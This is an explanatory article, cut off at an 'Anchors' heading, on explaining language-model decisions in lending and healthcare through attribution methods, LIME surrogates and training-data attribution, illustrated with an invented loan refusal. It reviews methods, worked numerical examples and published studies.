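# Explaining language model decisions in finance and healthcare with feature attribution, surrogate models and training-data attribution

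## What does it mean to explain a language model's decision?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, one small piece at a time. Banks, insurers and hospitals have begun to use these models in making decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan or how to treat a patient. Explaining such a decision means saying why the model produced this output and no other, in a form that is useful to, for example, an applicant disputing a refusal, a doctor who has to answer for a treatment, or a supervisor inspecting the lender. This is difficult because the output comes from arithmetic on billions of numbers, few of which mean anything on their own.

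Our running example is an invented case in which a lender's language model rejects a loan application. The applicant has made two late payments in a year (A), has a monthly income of 2,100 euros (B) and has moved house twice in two years (C).

### How a language model reaches an output

Before the model processes the text, software splits it into tokens, which can be common words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks. The figure "2,100" may well become three tokens, so someone who has a score for each token must still combine them to get a score for a fact such as the applicant's income. The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to answer. It includes the lender's instructions as well as the applicant's file, so rewording the instructions can change the decision even if the applicant's facts stay the same.

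The weights are the numbers that turn the prompt into an output. Training sets them, and they normally stay the same from one applicant to the next. What comes out is a probability for every token that could follow. Software picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is therefore a product:

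p(*y* | *x*) = p(*y*₁ | *x*) · p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) · p(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) · …

If the answer is a single word, a convenient measure of how strongly the model favors refusal is log p(refuse | *x*) − log p(approve | *x*), which is positive when refusal is more likely than approval. When the answer is sampled at random, the same input can be refused on one run and approved on the next, so it often makes more sense to explain the probabilities than the sampled word.

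Training has two stages. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of general text. In fine-tuning, the developer or a customer continues on a much smaller set of examples of the task at hand, such as old loan applications with their decisions. Sachan, Miller and Nguyen (2025), in *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions*, write the aim of fine-tuning as

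θ* = arg min L(*y*, *ŷ*(*x*, θ)),

that is, find the weights θ for which the loss L, a measure of the gap between the correct output *y* and the predicted output *ŷ*, is smallest. Doing this for all the weights is slow and expensive. A common shortcut, low-rank adaptation, freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small number of added ones. The bank's old cases then shape only the small addition, while whatever the model absorbed from general text remains in the frozen part.

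### Where the model enters the decision

In the invented case, the language model itself scores the applicant. Many researchers have tried this. Sachan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, Mistral and Llama models for underwriting decisions and designed the system to pass uncertain cases to a human expert. Golec and AlabdulJalil (2025), in *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk*, selected 60 papers from 2020 to 2025 on language models in credit risk. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic disciplines, cites a BERT model that Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo fine-tuned to read borrowers' own descriptions of their loans on peer-to-peer platforms, where conventional financial data are sparse. The review also reports that GPT-type models did worse than baselines such as XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, at predicting corporate credit ratings when the task depended on numbers.

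Banks seem to have been more cautious. The European Central Bank (ECB) held workshops with 13 banks between May and August 2025, and ten of them used AI for credit scoring. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), none reported using generative AI for this, and the banks gave development time, cost and trustworthiness as reasons. The models usually supported a human decision, though banks sometimes automated decisions on small retail loans. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, add that the scoring models were mainly decision trees, and they warn against generalising from such a small sample. The evidence is also self-reported and more than a year old.

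Broader figures on AI use do not show whether banks use language models to make decisions. According to an ECB speech in February 2026, more than 85% of large supervised banks use AI "in some form", which could include decision trees. In October 2026, Deutsche Bank's technology chief told Reuters that AI had cut the time for some decisions on smaller corporate loans from weeks to minutes, but the report does not specify whether a language model does any of the scoring.

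Cases where a model reads a file and writes something for a human decision-maker are much better documented. DBS, Singapore's largest bank, is giving about 1,500 relationship managers and credit risk managers AI agents, programs that carry out chains of tasks with limited supervision. According to finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers*, the agents combine annual reports, industry research and internal records into a first draft of the credit memo, the document that requests approval for a loan. A DBS executive told Computer Weekly that the draft is not ready for approval and the relationship manager still questions it through a chat window.

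Hospitals use language models in much the same way. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) names three systems that summarise patient records for staff: the one built into Epic's record software, Stanford's ChatEHR and Penn Medicine's Chart Hero. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026), Unell, Fuentes and colleagues collected 74,729 interactions over about seven months from a model that answers queries inside one academic medical centre's records.

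When a person makes a decision from a model's summary, the model still influences that decision because the person is relying on what it kept. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI-written chart summaries. The comments were mostly favourable, but among the inaccuracies the physicians reported, Lin and colleagues counted 46 omissions and 5 inventions. They also cite an evaluation of GPT-4's emergency department summaries in which the gap was much narrower, with omissions in 47% of summaries and inventions in 42%. One of the chart summaries described a patient's "moderate" aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "severe". If a doctor had acted on that word, an honest explanation of the treatment would have had to include where the summary's "severe" came from.

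A tool can also go from helping with decisions to making them without anyone planning it. Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) describes a hypothetical bank that buys a tool to enter borrowers' figures into standard tables. The tool starts to flag problems with loan conditions, then drafts parts of the credit memo, and eventually the risk ratings change with its output, though nobody has updated the credit policy. This is a lawyer's scenario, with no data on how often it happens, but it is plausible.

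A language model can also explain another model's score in words after the decision has been made. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 finance professionals. One had shown business colleagues charts of Shapley values, which measure how much each input contributed to a score, but the colleagues could not read the charts. Another used language models to make such values easier to understand. A third insisted on constant manual checks of the result.

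The checks matter because a language model can either describe in words a ranking of factors that another method has computed, or infer for itself which factors mattered. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) compared these two uses on credit-risk models and concluded that language models are best used to describe rankings that an auditor can check, and should not replace the methods that compute them.

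### Three questions about one refusal

The question "Why did the model refuse?" has at least three meanings. We write *x* for the prompt, *D* for the training data, θ(*D*) for the weights that training on *D* produces, and f(*x*, θ(*D*)) for the output, which here is the model's tendency to refuse.

Feature attribution holds the model's weights fixed and scores how much each part of the input *x* contributed to one output, with separate scores for the late payments, the income and the moves. A counterfactual explanation instead identifies a change to *x* that would have reversed the decision, such as a higher income.

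A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a language model's behaviour. Its builder collects the language model's outputs for many different applications and fits a rule short enough to read, perhaps "refuse if there are two late payments and the income is below 2,500 euros". The rule describes the language model's behaviour but isn't written anywhere inside it, and it can wrongly predict the model's decision for some applicants.

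Training-data attribution is used to find the training examples that shaped a decision. It holds the input *x* fixed and varies the training data *D* to estimate how the output would differ if the developer had left out certain examples or weighted them differently. For example, it might trace a loan denial to a batch of old files in which loan officers had turned down people who moved often.

All three answers can be correct and still highlight different things. Suppose the house moves (C) get a large attribution score. The applicant can see from the score that the moves counted against her, but the developer can't see from it that the model learned this from one batch of old files. A short rule may omit the moves altogether if they change the decision in only a few cases. The score is more useful than the files for disputing the refusal, but a developer who wants to repair the model needs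 the files.

To answer each question, we also need to know which output we are explaining. This is easy for a refusal. For a two-page summary of a patient's stay, f has to be something like the probability of one sentence given the text before it. An omission is harder still, because the sentence never appeared. The person asking has to notice that it is missing, supply it, and then ask why the model gave it a low probability.

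### Local and global, faithful and plausible

An explanation is local if it concerns one decision and global if it concerns the model's behaviour over all inputs. For the same model, it can be true that late payments counted most for one applicant, which is a local explanation, and that income counts most across all applicants, which is a global one. Attribution scores are usually first computed for a single decision. A surrogate is global if the simple model is fitted to every case, and local if it is fitted only to variations on a single case.

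Nearly every explanation available for a language model is post-hoc, meaning that it is computed after the fact for a model that wasn't built to be readable. Evite and colleagues contrast this with models that are readable from the start, such as linear scorecards, decision trees and lists of rules. A scorecard that subtracts a fixed number of points for each late payment needs no separate explanation of its score, because the subtraction is how it reaches the score. A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model, so it can differ from how the model reached its decision.

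Most later disputes depend on the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person. Evite and colleagues, citing a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, warn about explanations that are plausible but not faithful, especially when a language model writes them. For example, the applicant might receive a letter that attributes the refusal to her two late payments, a reason any loan officer would find convincing. But if the model still refuses her when the late payments are deleted from her file, and approves her when the house moves are deleted instead, the letter's explanation is probably false as an account of this model.

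A faithful explanation can also seem implausible. One interviewee had built a credit model that counted having a personal loan but no credit card against the customer. The team found this counter-intuitive and had to defend it to the business side. An explanation that left this factor out would have been easier to accept but less faithful. So when a panel of experts finds an explanation sensible, they have measured its plausibility, which is weak evidence about the model.

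A self-explanation is the set of reasons a language model gives for its own output. It requires particular care to interpret because the model generates those reasons token by token, like any other text, and this process doesn't guarantee that they match the computation behind the decision.

### Who asks, and what they can reach

People want explanations for different purposes, and they also differ in what they can examine. The table shows the usual arrangement, which contracts and legal powers can change.

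| Who asks | What they need | What they can usually reach |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant or patient | The specific ground for the decision, and what to correct or dispute | Their own file and whatever the institution tells them |
| Loan officer or clinician | Whether the output fits this file, and what the model missed | The file, the output and often further queries |
| Internal validator | Whether the model behaves acceptably over many cases | Queries in bulk; the institution's fine-tuning data; weights if it runs the model itself |
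| Supervisor | Whether the institution can account for the model and control it | Documents, records and the tests it can demand |
| Developer | Which inputs or training examples cause an error | Weights and training data |

Evite and colleagues interviewed a consultant who certifies AI systems, who described how explanations change along this range. The end user gets something like "no, because your balance is too low". Auditors and developers, who trace the decision back through earlier steps, need more technical detail. The study covered only professionals, most of them European, so it is a poor guide to what applicants find useful. The ECB found that banks had no shared understanding of what explainability means in practice. Some banks could name the risk drivers behind an output but could not explain the detailed decision process.

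Some evidence from hospitals suggests that whether an answer is useful depends on the reader as well as the text. Unell and colleagues tried to predict which answers staff would reject, using 878 queries rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Adding the user's role, the department and the choice of model to the wording of the query improved the prediction by 16.3%, to 0.719 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Few users left ratings, and they rated answers in general rather than explanations, but the result suggests that departments differed in what they found useful.

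Which of the three questions a person can investigate depends on their access to the model. Someone who can only query it can delete the late payments from the file and query it again, or collect enough outputs to fit a surrogate. Attribution methods that trace the calculation backwards through the model need its weights, and methods that estimate the effect of a training example generally need both the weights and the training data. Queries also cost money. One interviewee in the finance study called the search for counterfactuals "very expensive" for a big model, and another said that the bank's cost centres watch the number of calls.

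The hospital system that Unell and colleagues studied sends its queries to models hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud. A hospital using hosted models normally sees their replies but not their weights. A hospital or lender can instead run an open model on its own machines, as in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), where several open models answered questions about patients without sending any data outside. But developers who publish a model's weights often withhold the pretraining text, so a lender that fine-tunes an open model can search its own old loan files for the source of a refusal, but not the general text from which the model first learned what a late payment is.

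## How do attribution methods score the parts of an input?

A feature attribution score always comes from a comparison. We can claim that two late payments raised the applicant's chance of refusal only if we know what that chance would be without them. The most direct method, leave-one-out, removes one part of the input at a time, runs the model again and records the change in its output. Anyone who can query the model can use this method, which takes *n* + 1 queries for a file with *n* parts.

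Leave-one-out can give very misleading scores when parts of the input overlap. Suppose a file contains two warnings, and either would be enough for a refusal. Removing one changes nothing because the other is still there, so both score zero, even though together they caused the refusal. The Shapley value addresses this by testing each part with every combination of the others. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its players.

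### Shapley values in the loan case

We again label the applicant's late payments A, her income of 2,100 euros B and her house moves C. Removing a fact from her file here means replacing it with the same fact about a reference applicant, who has no late payments, earns 3,500 euros and hasn't moved. The reference applicant is the baseline. These are the invented refusal probabilities for every mixture of the two files:

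| Facts from the applicant's own file | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| A | 0.50 |
| B | 0.30 |
| C | 0.20 |
| A and B | 0.80 |
| A and C | 0.50 |
| B and C | 0.40 |
| A, B and C | 0.80 |

We start from the reference applicant and put in the real facts one at a time. In the order A, B, C, the probability goes from 0.20 to 0.50, then to 0.80, and stays there. The late payments and the income add 0.30 each and the moves add nothing. In the order B, C, A, the income adds only 0.10. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all six:

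| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| C, A, B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.367** | **0.217** | **0.017** |

The averages sum to 0.60, the gap between the applicant's 0.80 and the reference applicant's 0.20. Leave-one-out would have given 0.40, 0.30 and 0, which sum to 0.70, because it counts the joint effect of late payments and low income twice, once for each.

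The small score for the house moves comes from a single row, because moves matter only for someone with a low income and no late payments. This applicant has late payments, so her probability of refusal would still be 0.80 if she had never moved. A positive Shapley value therefore doesn't mean that changing the fact would have changed the outcome.

The general formula is

φᵢ = Σ over *S* ⊆ *N*∖{*i*} of [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ v(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − v(*S*) ].

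*N* is the set of all *n* features, *S* is any group of them without feature *i*, and v(*S*) is the output when only the features in *S* come from the applicant's file. The fraction is the share of feature orders in which the features in *S*, and no others, come before *i*. For the late payments, the sum is ⅓ · 0.30 + ⅙ · 0.50 + ⅙ · 0.30 + ⅓ · 0.40 = 0.367.

Shapley's formula is well regarded in large part because he proved that it is the only one that meets four conditions, or axioms, which Sarpong and Commey (2026) list in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The scores must sum to the total change (efficiency). Two features that make the same difference to every group must score the same (symmetry). A feature that never makes a difference must score zero (null player). If one model's output is a weighted sum of two others', its scores must be the same weighted sum of theirs (linearity).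 The proof assumes v is already defined, so it doesn't establish what it means for a feature to be absent.

### What the applicant is compared with

If the lender instead picks a reference applicant who also earns 2,100 euros, swapping the incomes changes nothing, so income scores zero. The reference applicant's probability of refusal rises to 0.30, which leaves 0.50 to divide between the late payments (0.45) and the moves (0.05). Both sets of scores are correct for the same model and applicant, but the first compares the applicant with someone better paid and the second with someone on the same income. A lender's choice of baseline can therefore remove a factor from the explanation, perhaps without the lender noticing.

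Software can average over many reference applicants instead of using just one. The interventional approach fills in the missing facts from other applicants without regard to the rest of the file. This can produce improbable applicants, such as a student with thirty years of employment. The conditional approach uses only applicants who match the facts already present. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree only when the features are statistically independent. The conditional approach can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. For example, if people who move often tend to earn less, learning that an applicant moves often raises the expected chance of refusal, even if the model uses income alone.

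*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known family of tools for estimating Shapley values. The paper defines the scores with the conditional average but suggests assuming the features are independent to simplify the estimate. Someone who receives SHAP scores from a lender should therefore ask which of these two ways the software used to treat absent features.

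### Why exact scores are expensive

Three features gave eight combinations, and *n* features give 2ⁿ. With 20 features there are 1,048,576, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond that point. An algorithm called TreeSHAP makes it feasible for the decision trees that many banks use for scoring by exploiting their branching structure, but language models have no comparable shortcut.

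The software usually estimates the scores by sampling. It adds the features in many random orders and averages what each feature contributes. The variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of orders, so halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. For 20 features, 200 random orders need about 4,000 model queries.

Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's own method, samples combinations instead of orders. It fits a linear model that predicts the output from which features are present, much as LIME does, and the coefficients become the scores. A combination with *k* of the *n* features present gets the weight

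(*n* − 1) / [ C(*n*, *k*) · *k* · (*n* − *k*) ],

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of combinations of that size. The weight is largest when nearly all or nearly none of the features are present. With every combination included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values, and with a sample they are estimates. Kernel SHAP needs only queries, and Lundberg and Lee found that it takes fewer of them than sampling orders for similar accuracy.

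### Integrated gradients

Someone who has the model's weights can use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when an input number changes slightly. For text, a language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and these numbers are the inputs.

The gradient at an input can be a misleading score. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although *x* is responsible for the entire rise. A similar problem can arise when an applicant is almost certain to be refused, because small changes to her file barely change the probability of refusal.

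Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline *x*′ to the actual input *x*:

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα

At α = 0 the input is the baseline, and at α = 1 it is the real file. The scores sum to f(*x*) − f(*x*′). A token's score is the sum of the scores for all the numbers in its embedding. The software approximates the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the right total, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Each step takes one gradient calculation, regardless of the number of tokens.

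Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different scores without either being wrong. For example, a model might output the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number because it is the smaller one all along the path from baseline to input. Shapley values give each number half the credit because the output rises only once both have changed from 0 to their input values. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

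The baseline is less intuitive for text than for loan fields. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of all zeros, which doesn't correspond to any word. They justify this choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

The scores can also fail to add up to the change in the model's output. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) tested a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many internal blocks. The choice of blocks can jump along the path, and gradients don't capture these jumps. Over 60 questions, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the output change was 56% of that change with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Keeping the choice of blocks fixed reduced the gap to 17% at 200 steps. The ranking of tokens was still much better than random, but a validator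 should check the sum before reporting that income contributed a certain fraction of the result.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and passes it backwards through the network until it reaches the input tokens. Each unit in a layer divides the relevance it receives among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If two units contributed 3 and 1 to a third unit that has a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2. In symbols, the relevance of unit *i* is

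Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ ) · Rⱼ,

where zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit *i* to unit *j* in the next layer. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.

Decomposition-based attribution is straightforward where a network only adds up weighted inputs. Transformers, the networks behind language models, also multiply computed quantities by one another and rescale them, and *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that both operations need their own rules. The method requires the model's weights, as well as code adapted to the type of network, but it takes little compute to run. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes a version that takes a single backward pass, compared with the dozens or hundreds that integrated gradients need.

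The extra rules can make the scores depend on how a network arranges its calculation, as *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows with a multiplication. Let the output be 2 · 3 · 4 = 24, and let every multiplication split its relevance equally between its two factors. A network that computes (2 · 3) · 4 assigns 6, 6 and 12 to the three inputs, while one that computes 2 · (3 · 4) assigns 12, 6 and 6. The two networks give identical outputs for every input, so the scores differ only because the multiplications are grouped differently. Leave-one-out, which assigns 24 to each input in both networks, and integrated gradients avoid this problem because they depend only on the function.

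You and colleagues then compared two variants of relevance propagation on BERT, a small, older language model, using two sets of texts. One variant sends relevance through the attention weights, which the next heading explains, and the other treats them as constants. The variant with constant weights agreed better with leave-one-out, but the other does better on tests that delete or insert words in order of their scores, so which variant is better depends on the test.

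### Why researchers dispute attention weights

Attention is the step in which a transformer combines information from different tokens. For each token, the model computes a weight for every token it can draw on, turns each of those tokens into a list of numbers called a value vector, and adds up the vectors in proportion to their weights. The weights sum to one, so a display with 40% of the attention on "late payments" looks like an explanation. Anyone who runs the model can get the weights with almost no extra computation, since the model already computes them.

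An attention weight measures only how much of a value vector enters the sum, not what the vector contains or what later layers do with the result. If two tokens have almost the same value vector, shifting weight from one to the other barely changes the output. The model can therefore make the same decision with very different attention patterns.

Information can also bypass the attention step. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection in 2017 about an older kind of network, in which a word could influence the output through the network's memory as well as through attention. For transformers, You and colleagues point to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and to the residual connections, which carry a token's numbers around the attention step. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights across layers to trace information back to the input, but it leaves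 out the same components. You and colleagues also cite a 2020 finding that transformers can perform surprisingly well with hard-coded attention patterns that don't depend on the input.

Attention weights are part of the model's computation, so a developer can change one and measure the effect on the output. That measurement, rather than the weight alone, would support an explanation, because a high weight could have a large effect or none.

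### Dividing a text and removing parts of it

A table of loan data is already divided into features, but someone has to decide how to divide a prompt. Tokens are the obvious choice computationally, but they are often a bad choice for readers. Deleting one token from an income of "2,100" may leave "100", which tests the effect of a much lower income rather than a missing one. In a medical note, deleting "no" from "no chest pain" reverses the finding. Treating whole fields or sentences as features avoids most of these problems and requires fewer queries, but a long sentence may contain several facts that share one score.

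*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, a tool that divides text into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words. Users can exclude parts of the input from scoring, such as the standing instructions. This makes the result easier to read, but if the lender's excluded instructions contain the rule that caused the refusal, that rule won't receive a score.

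Removal is also ambiguous. MExGen drops the text, so if we remove the applicant's income, the model receives an application with no income stated, which may itself be a reason to refuse. Deleting the line tests how the decision depends on whether income is stated, whereas replacing 2,100 euros with 3,500 tests how it depends on the amount. A lender that reports an "income score" should specify which of these it measured.

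### Scoring an answer in words

All these methods need the output to be a number. For a one-word decision, this number can be the probability of "refuse". For a longer answer, MExGen uses the average log-probability of the tokens in the original answer, recomputed with part of the prompt removed. If removing a paragraph makes the original answer much less probable, the paragraph scores highly. Many hosted services don't provide these probabilities, so MExGen can instead generate a new answer from the shortened prompt and measure how similar it is to the original.

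Log-probabilities and text similarity often rank the parts of an input differently. In a test on news summaries, the two rankings had correlations of only 0.43 to 0.58, where 1 means identical order. Similarity measures can miss a reversed decision, since "we approve the loan" and "we do not approve the loan" share most of their words.

Even the form in which a probability is expressed can affect the attribution scores. Nguyen applied integrated gradients to the same generated token using its probability, its log-probability and its logit, the raw score from which the model computes the probability. The resulting rankings of prompt tokens had correlations between 0.47 and 0.62. The effect is smaller in the loan case, where replacing the probability with log p(refuse) − log p(approve) only changes the late payments' share of the total from 61% to 60%.

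### When the same prompt gets different answers

Shapley's proof assumes that v(*S*) is a fixed number, which isn't true when the model samples its answers at random. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) worked out in *llmSHAP* which of the axioms still hold in that case.

In the order A, B, C, the software needs the result for A and B twice, once to measure what the income adds and once to measure what the moves add after it. If it estimates the refusal rate separately each time and gets 0.80 and then 0.76, the moves appear to add 0.04, and the contributions in this order sum to 0.64 instead of 0.60. The simplest fix is to store the first result for each combination and reuse it. Naudot and colleagues compare this with two methods that need less computation, leave-one-out and a sliding window. The sliding window computes Shapley values for a few neighbouring parts at a time and keeps the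 rest of the prompt in place.

| Method | Queries for *n* parts | Queries for 10 parts | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, new answer each time | *n* · 2ⁿ | 10,240 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley, stored answers | 2ⁿ | 1,024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window of 3 parts | 2³ · (*n* − 2) | 64 | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | *n* + 1 | 11 | No | Yes | Yes |

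The "yes" for the null player guarantees a score of zero only if every measured difference is zero, and random answers will rarely produce that, even for a fact the model ignores. Storing answers makes the scores add up again, but they then depend on a single random answer per combination, and Naudot and colleagues warn that users may think the model is more consistent than it is. Averaging several answers per combination reduces the noise but doesn't make the scores add up. Their proof implies that a lender could get both benefits by storing the averages. A lender that can read the probability of "refuse" directly doesn't need to sample answers.

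Naudot and colleagues also tested the methods on GPT-4.1 mini by asking it to name a disease from a list of symptoms. The scores from stored answers stayed closest to the standard Shapley scores as the number of symptoms varied, while leave-one-out fluctuated and the sliding window fell in between. The standard scores were themselves based on random answers, so the experiment measures agreement between methods and can't show which symptoms the model relied on.

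### Long files

A patient's record can run to thousands of words, too many to test in combination. MExGen scores large units first, splits only the highest-scoring ones and then scores all the units again. Suppose a record has 40 paragraphs and 2,000 words. Scoring the paragraphs, splitting the top three into 20 sentences and then splitting the top three sentences into 45 words takes about 200 leave-one-out queries, compared with about 2,000 for scoring every word. MExGen can also use simplified versions of LIME and SHAP, for which the number of queries also grows in proportion to the number of units.

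Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the rankings by deleting the highest-scoring text and measuring how much the output changed. MExGen beat PartitionSHAP, a version of SHAP for long texts, in seven of eight model-dataset pairs. The largest gap was for Llama 3 answering questions about short passages, where MExGen's variants scored between 54.9 and 57.0 and PartitionSHAP scored 38.5. Plain leave-one-out was nearly as good as the more complex variants. MExGen also beat the language models' own rankings of their inputs, although the margin was small (14.1 against 13.5) for DeepSeek-V3 on one set of news articles.

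These texts were news articles and encyclopedia passages. Patient records, unlike them, often repeat a diagnosis in several notes. If two paragraphs both mention it, deleting either one may leave the model's output unchanged, so both get low scores in the first round and MExGen never splits them. This problem affects leave-one-out most, because it never deletes both paragraphs together.

### Words the model wrote itself

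Suppose the lender's model writes "The applicant has a low income. Decision: refuse." When it produces "refuse", its first sentence is already part of its input, so attribution may give much of the credit to the words "low income" in that sentence. This would correctly identify what helped to predict "refuse", but not which facts in the application led to the refusal. Nguyen calls confusing the two the "self-attribution fallacy".

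In an experiment with 120 general-knowledge questions and answers of at most 16 tokens, Nguyen found that the model's own earlier words received 29% of the total attribution, the question 25%, and the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions, 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, many of which carry no content. When Nguyen kept the model's earlier words in place but scored only the prompt, almost half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens changed. These results come from one model and one attribution method, and the share for the model's own earlier words could well be larger when it writes a page of reasoning before its decision.

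Pramanik and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that most attribution methods suit models that encode a finished text and fail to capture how a model generates text one token at a time. Their method adds second derivatives, which show how the effect of one token depends on others, and a measure of the information lost when a token is hidden. They report more faithful scores than existing methods, partly on a dataset they built. HETA needs access to the model's weights, and second derivatives take more computation than ordinary gradients.

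Keeping the model's earlier words fixed can hide an input's effect. If the applicant's income affected the decision only by leading the model to write "low income", income may score close to zero when that sentence is fixed. To capture the effect, the lender has to change the income, let the model write its whole answer again and count how often it refuses the loan. MExGen's log-probability score keeps the original answer fixed and its similarity scores use a new one, so they measure different things, which may partly explain why their rankings differ.

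Nguyen proposes that every set of scores should come with an "attribution contract" stating the number being explained, what stays fixed, which output is the target, how the model generates text and which parts of the input can receive a score. For the loan, the contract might specify that the scores explain the log-probability of "refuse", that the model's preceding sentence stays fixed and that only the fields of the application receive scores. The applicant would also need to know the baseline, because without it she can't tell whether a score of zero for income means that the model ignored her income or that the lender compared her with someone who earns the same.

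## How can rules and counterfactuals approximate the model?

Attribution scores show how much each fact counted towards one output, but they don't predict what the model would do with a different file. Surrogate models predict this for many files, and counterfactual explanations predict it for one specific change to a file.

### LIME: a simple formula around one decision

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which approximates a model only near one case. For a text, LIME deletes random selections of words, runs the model on each shortened version and records the outputs. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the output from the presence or absence of each word, and uses the formula's coefficients as the explanation. Versions closer to the original text get more weight in the fit.

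In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*) · [f(*z*) − *g*(*z*′)]² + Ω(*g*), where π(*z*) = exp(−D(*x*, *z*)² / σ²).

Here *z* is a variant of the original text *x*, and *z*′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which words the variant keeps. The weight π shrinks as the distance D from the original grows, and σ sets how quickly. Ω penalises complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues cap the number of words in the formula.

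We can fit such a formula to the eight mixtures of the applicant's file and the reference applicant's. If each replaced fact cuts a variant's weight to a quarter, the result is

probability of refusal ≈ 0.110 + 0.396 · A + 0.276 · B + 0.016 · C,

where A (late payments), B (income) and C (house moves) are 1 if the fact comes from the applicant's own file and 0 otherwise. For her actual file the formula gives 0.798, very close to the model's 0.80. For the reference applicant, who is furthest away, it gives 0.11 when the model gives 0.20. The formula is good near the case and poor far from it, as one would expect of a local surrogate.

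The coefficients depend on σ. If all eight variants have equal weight, the coefficient for income is 0.225. If the nearest variants receive almost all the weight, it approaches income's leave-one-out score of 0.30. Both values are valid, but they describe neighbourhoods of different sizes.

Even a rough local formula can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. They found that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism class. But they acknowledge that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear formula. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the model on the sampled variants and showing the result to the user.

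### Why repeated LIME runs can differ

With three facts, the software can query every variant. A file with 40 facts has about 1.1 trillion variants, so the software queries a random sample, which differs from run to run. In our small example, the house moves can matter only in the two variants with a low income and no late payments. If the sample misses both, the formula 0.20 + 0.30 · A + 0.30 · B fits the other six exactly. The moves then score zero, even though the measured fit is perfect.

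A model that samples its answers at random adds more variation. Fixing the software's random seed only hides the problem, because each run then repeats the same selection of variants. More queries reduce the noise. Ribeiro and colleagues report that 5,000 samples took under three seconds for a model made of 1,000 decision trees, but with that many samples, a lender would need 5,000 language model calls to explain one refusal.

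Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that instability can't be corrected, because it follows from approximating a complex function with a simpler one. This seems too strong for sampling noise, which shrinks as the sample grows. It is more convincing for the choices of σ and how to generate variants, because running more queries doesn't determine either one.

Stability isn't enough to make a surrogate good, either. According to *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), the near-perfect stability of LIME variants with linear formulas often comes from their inflexibility. On a table of diabetes data, the linear formula reached an R² of 0.886, meaning it reproduced about 89% of the variation in the model's output. A tree trained like a neural network reached 0.920, while an ordinary decision tree reached only 0.562.

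### Anchors: rules with a stated precision

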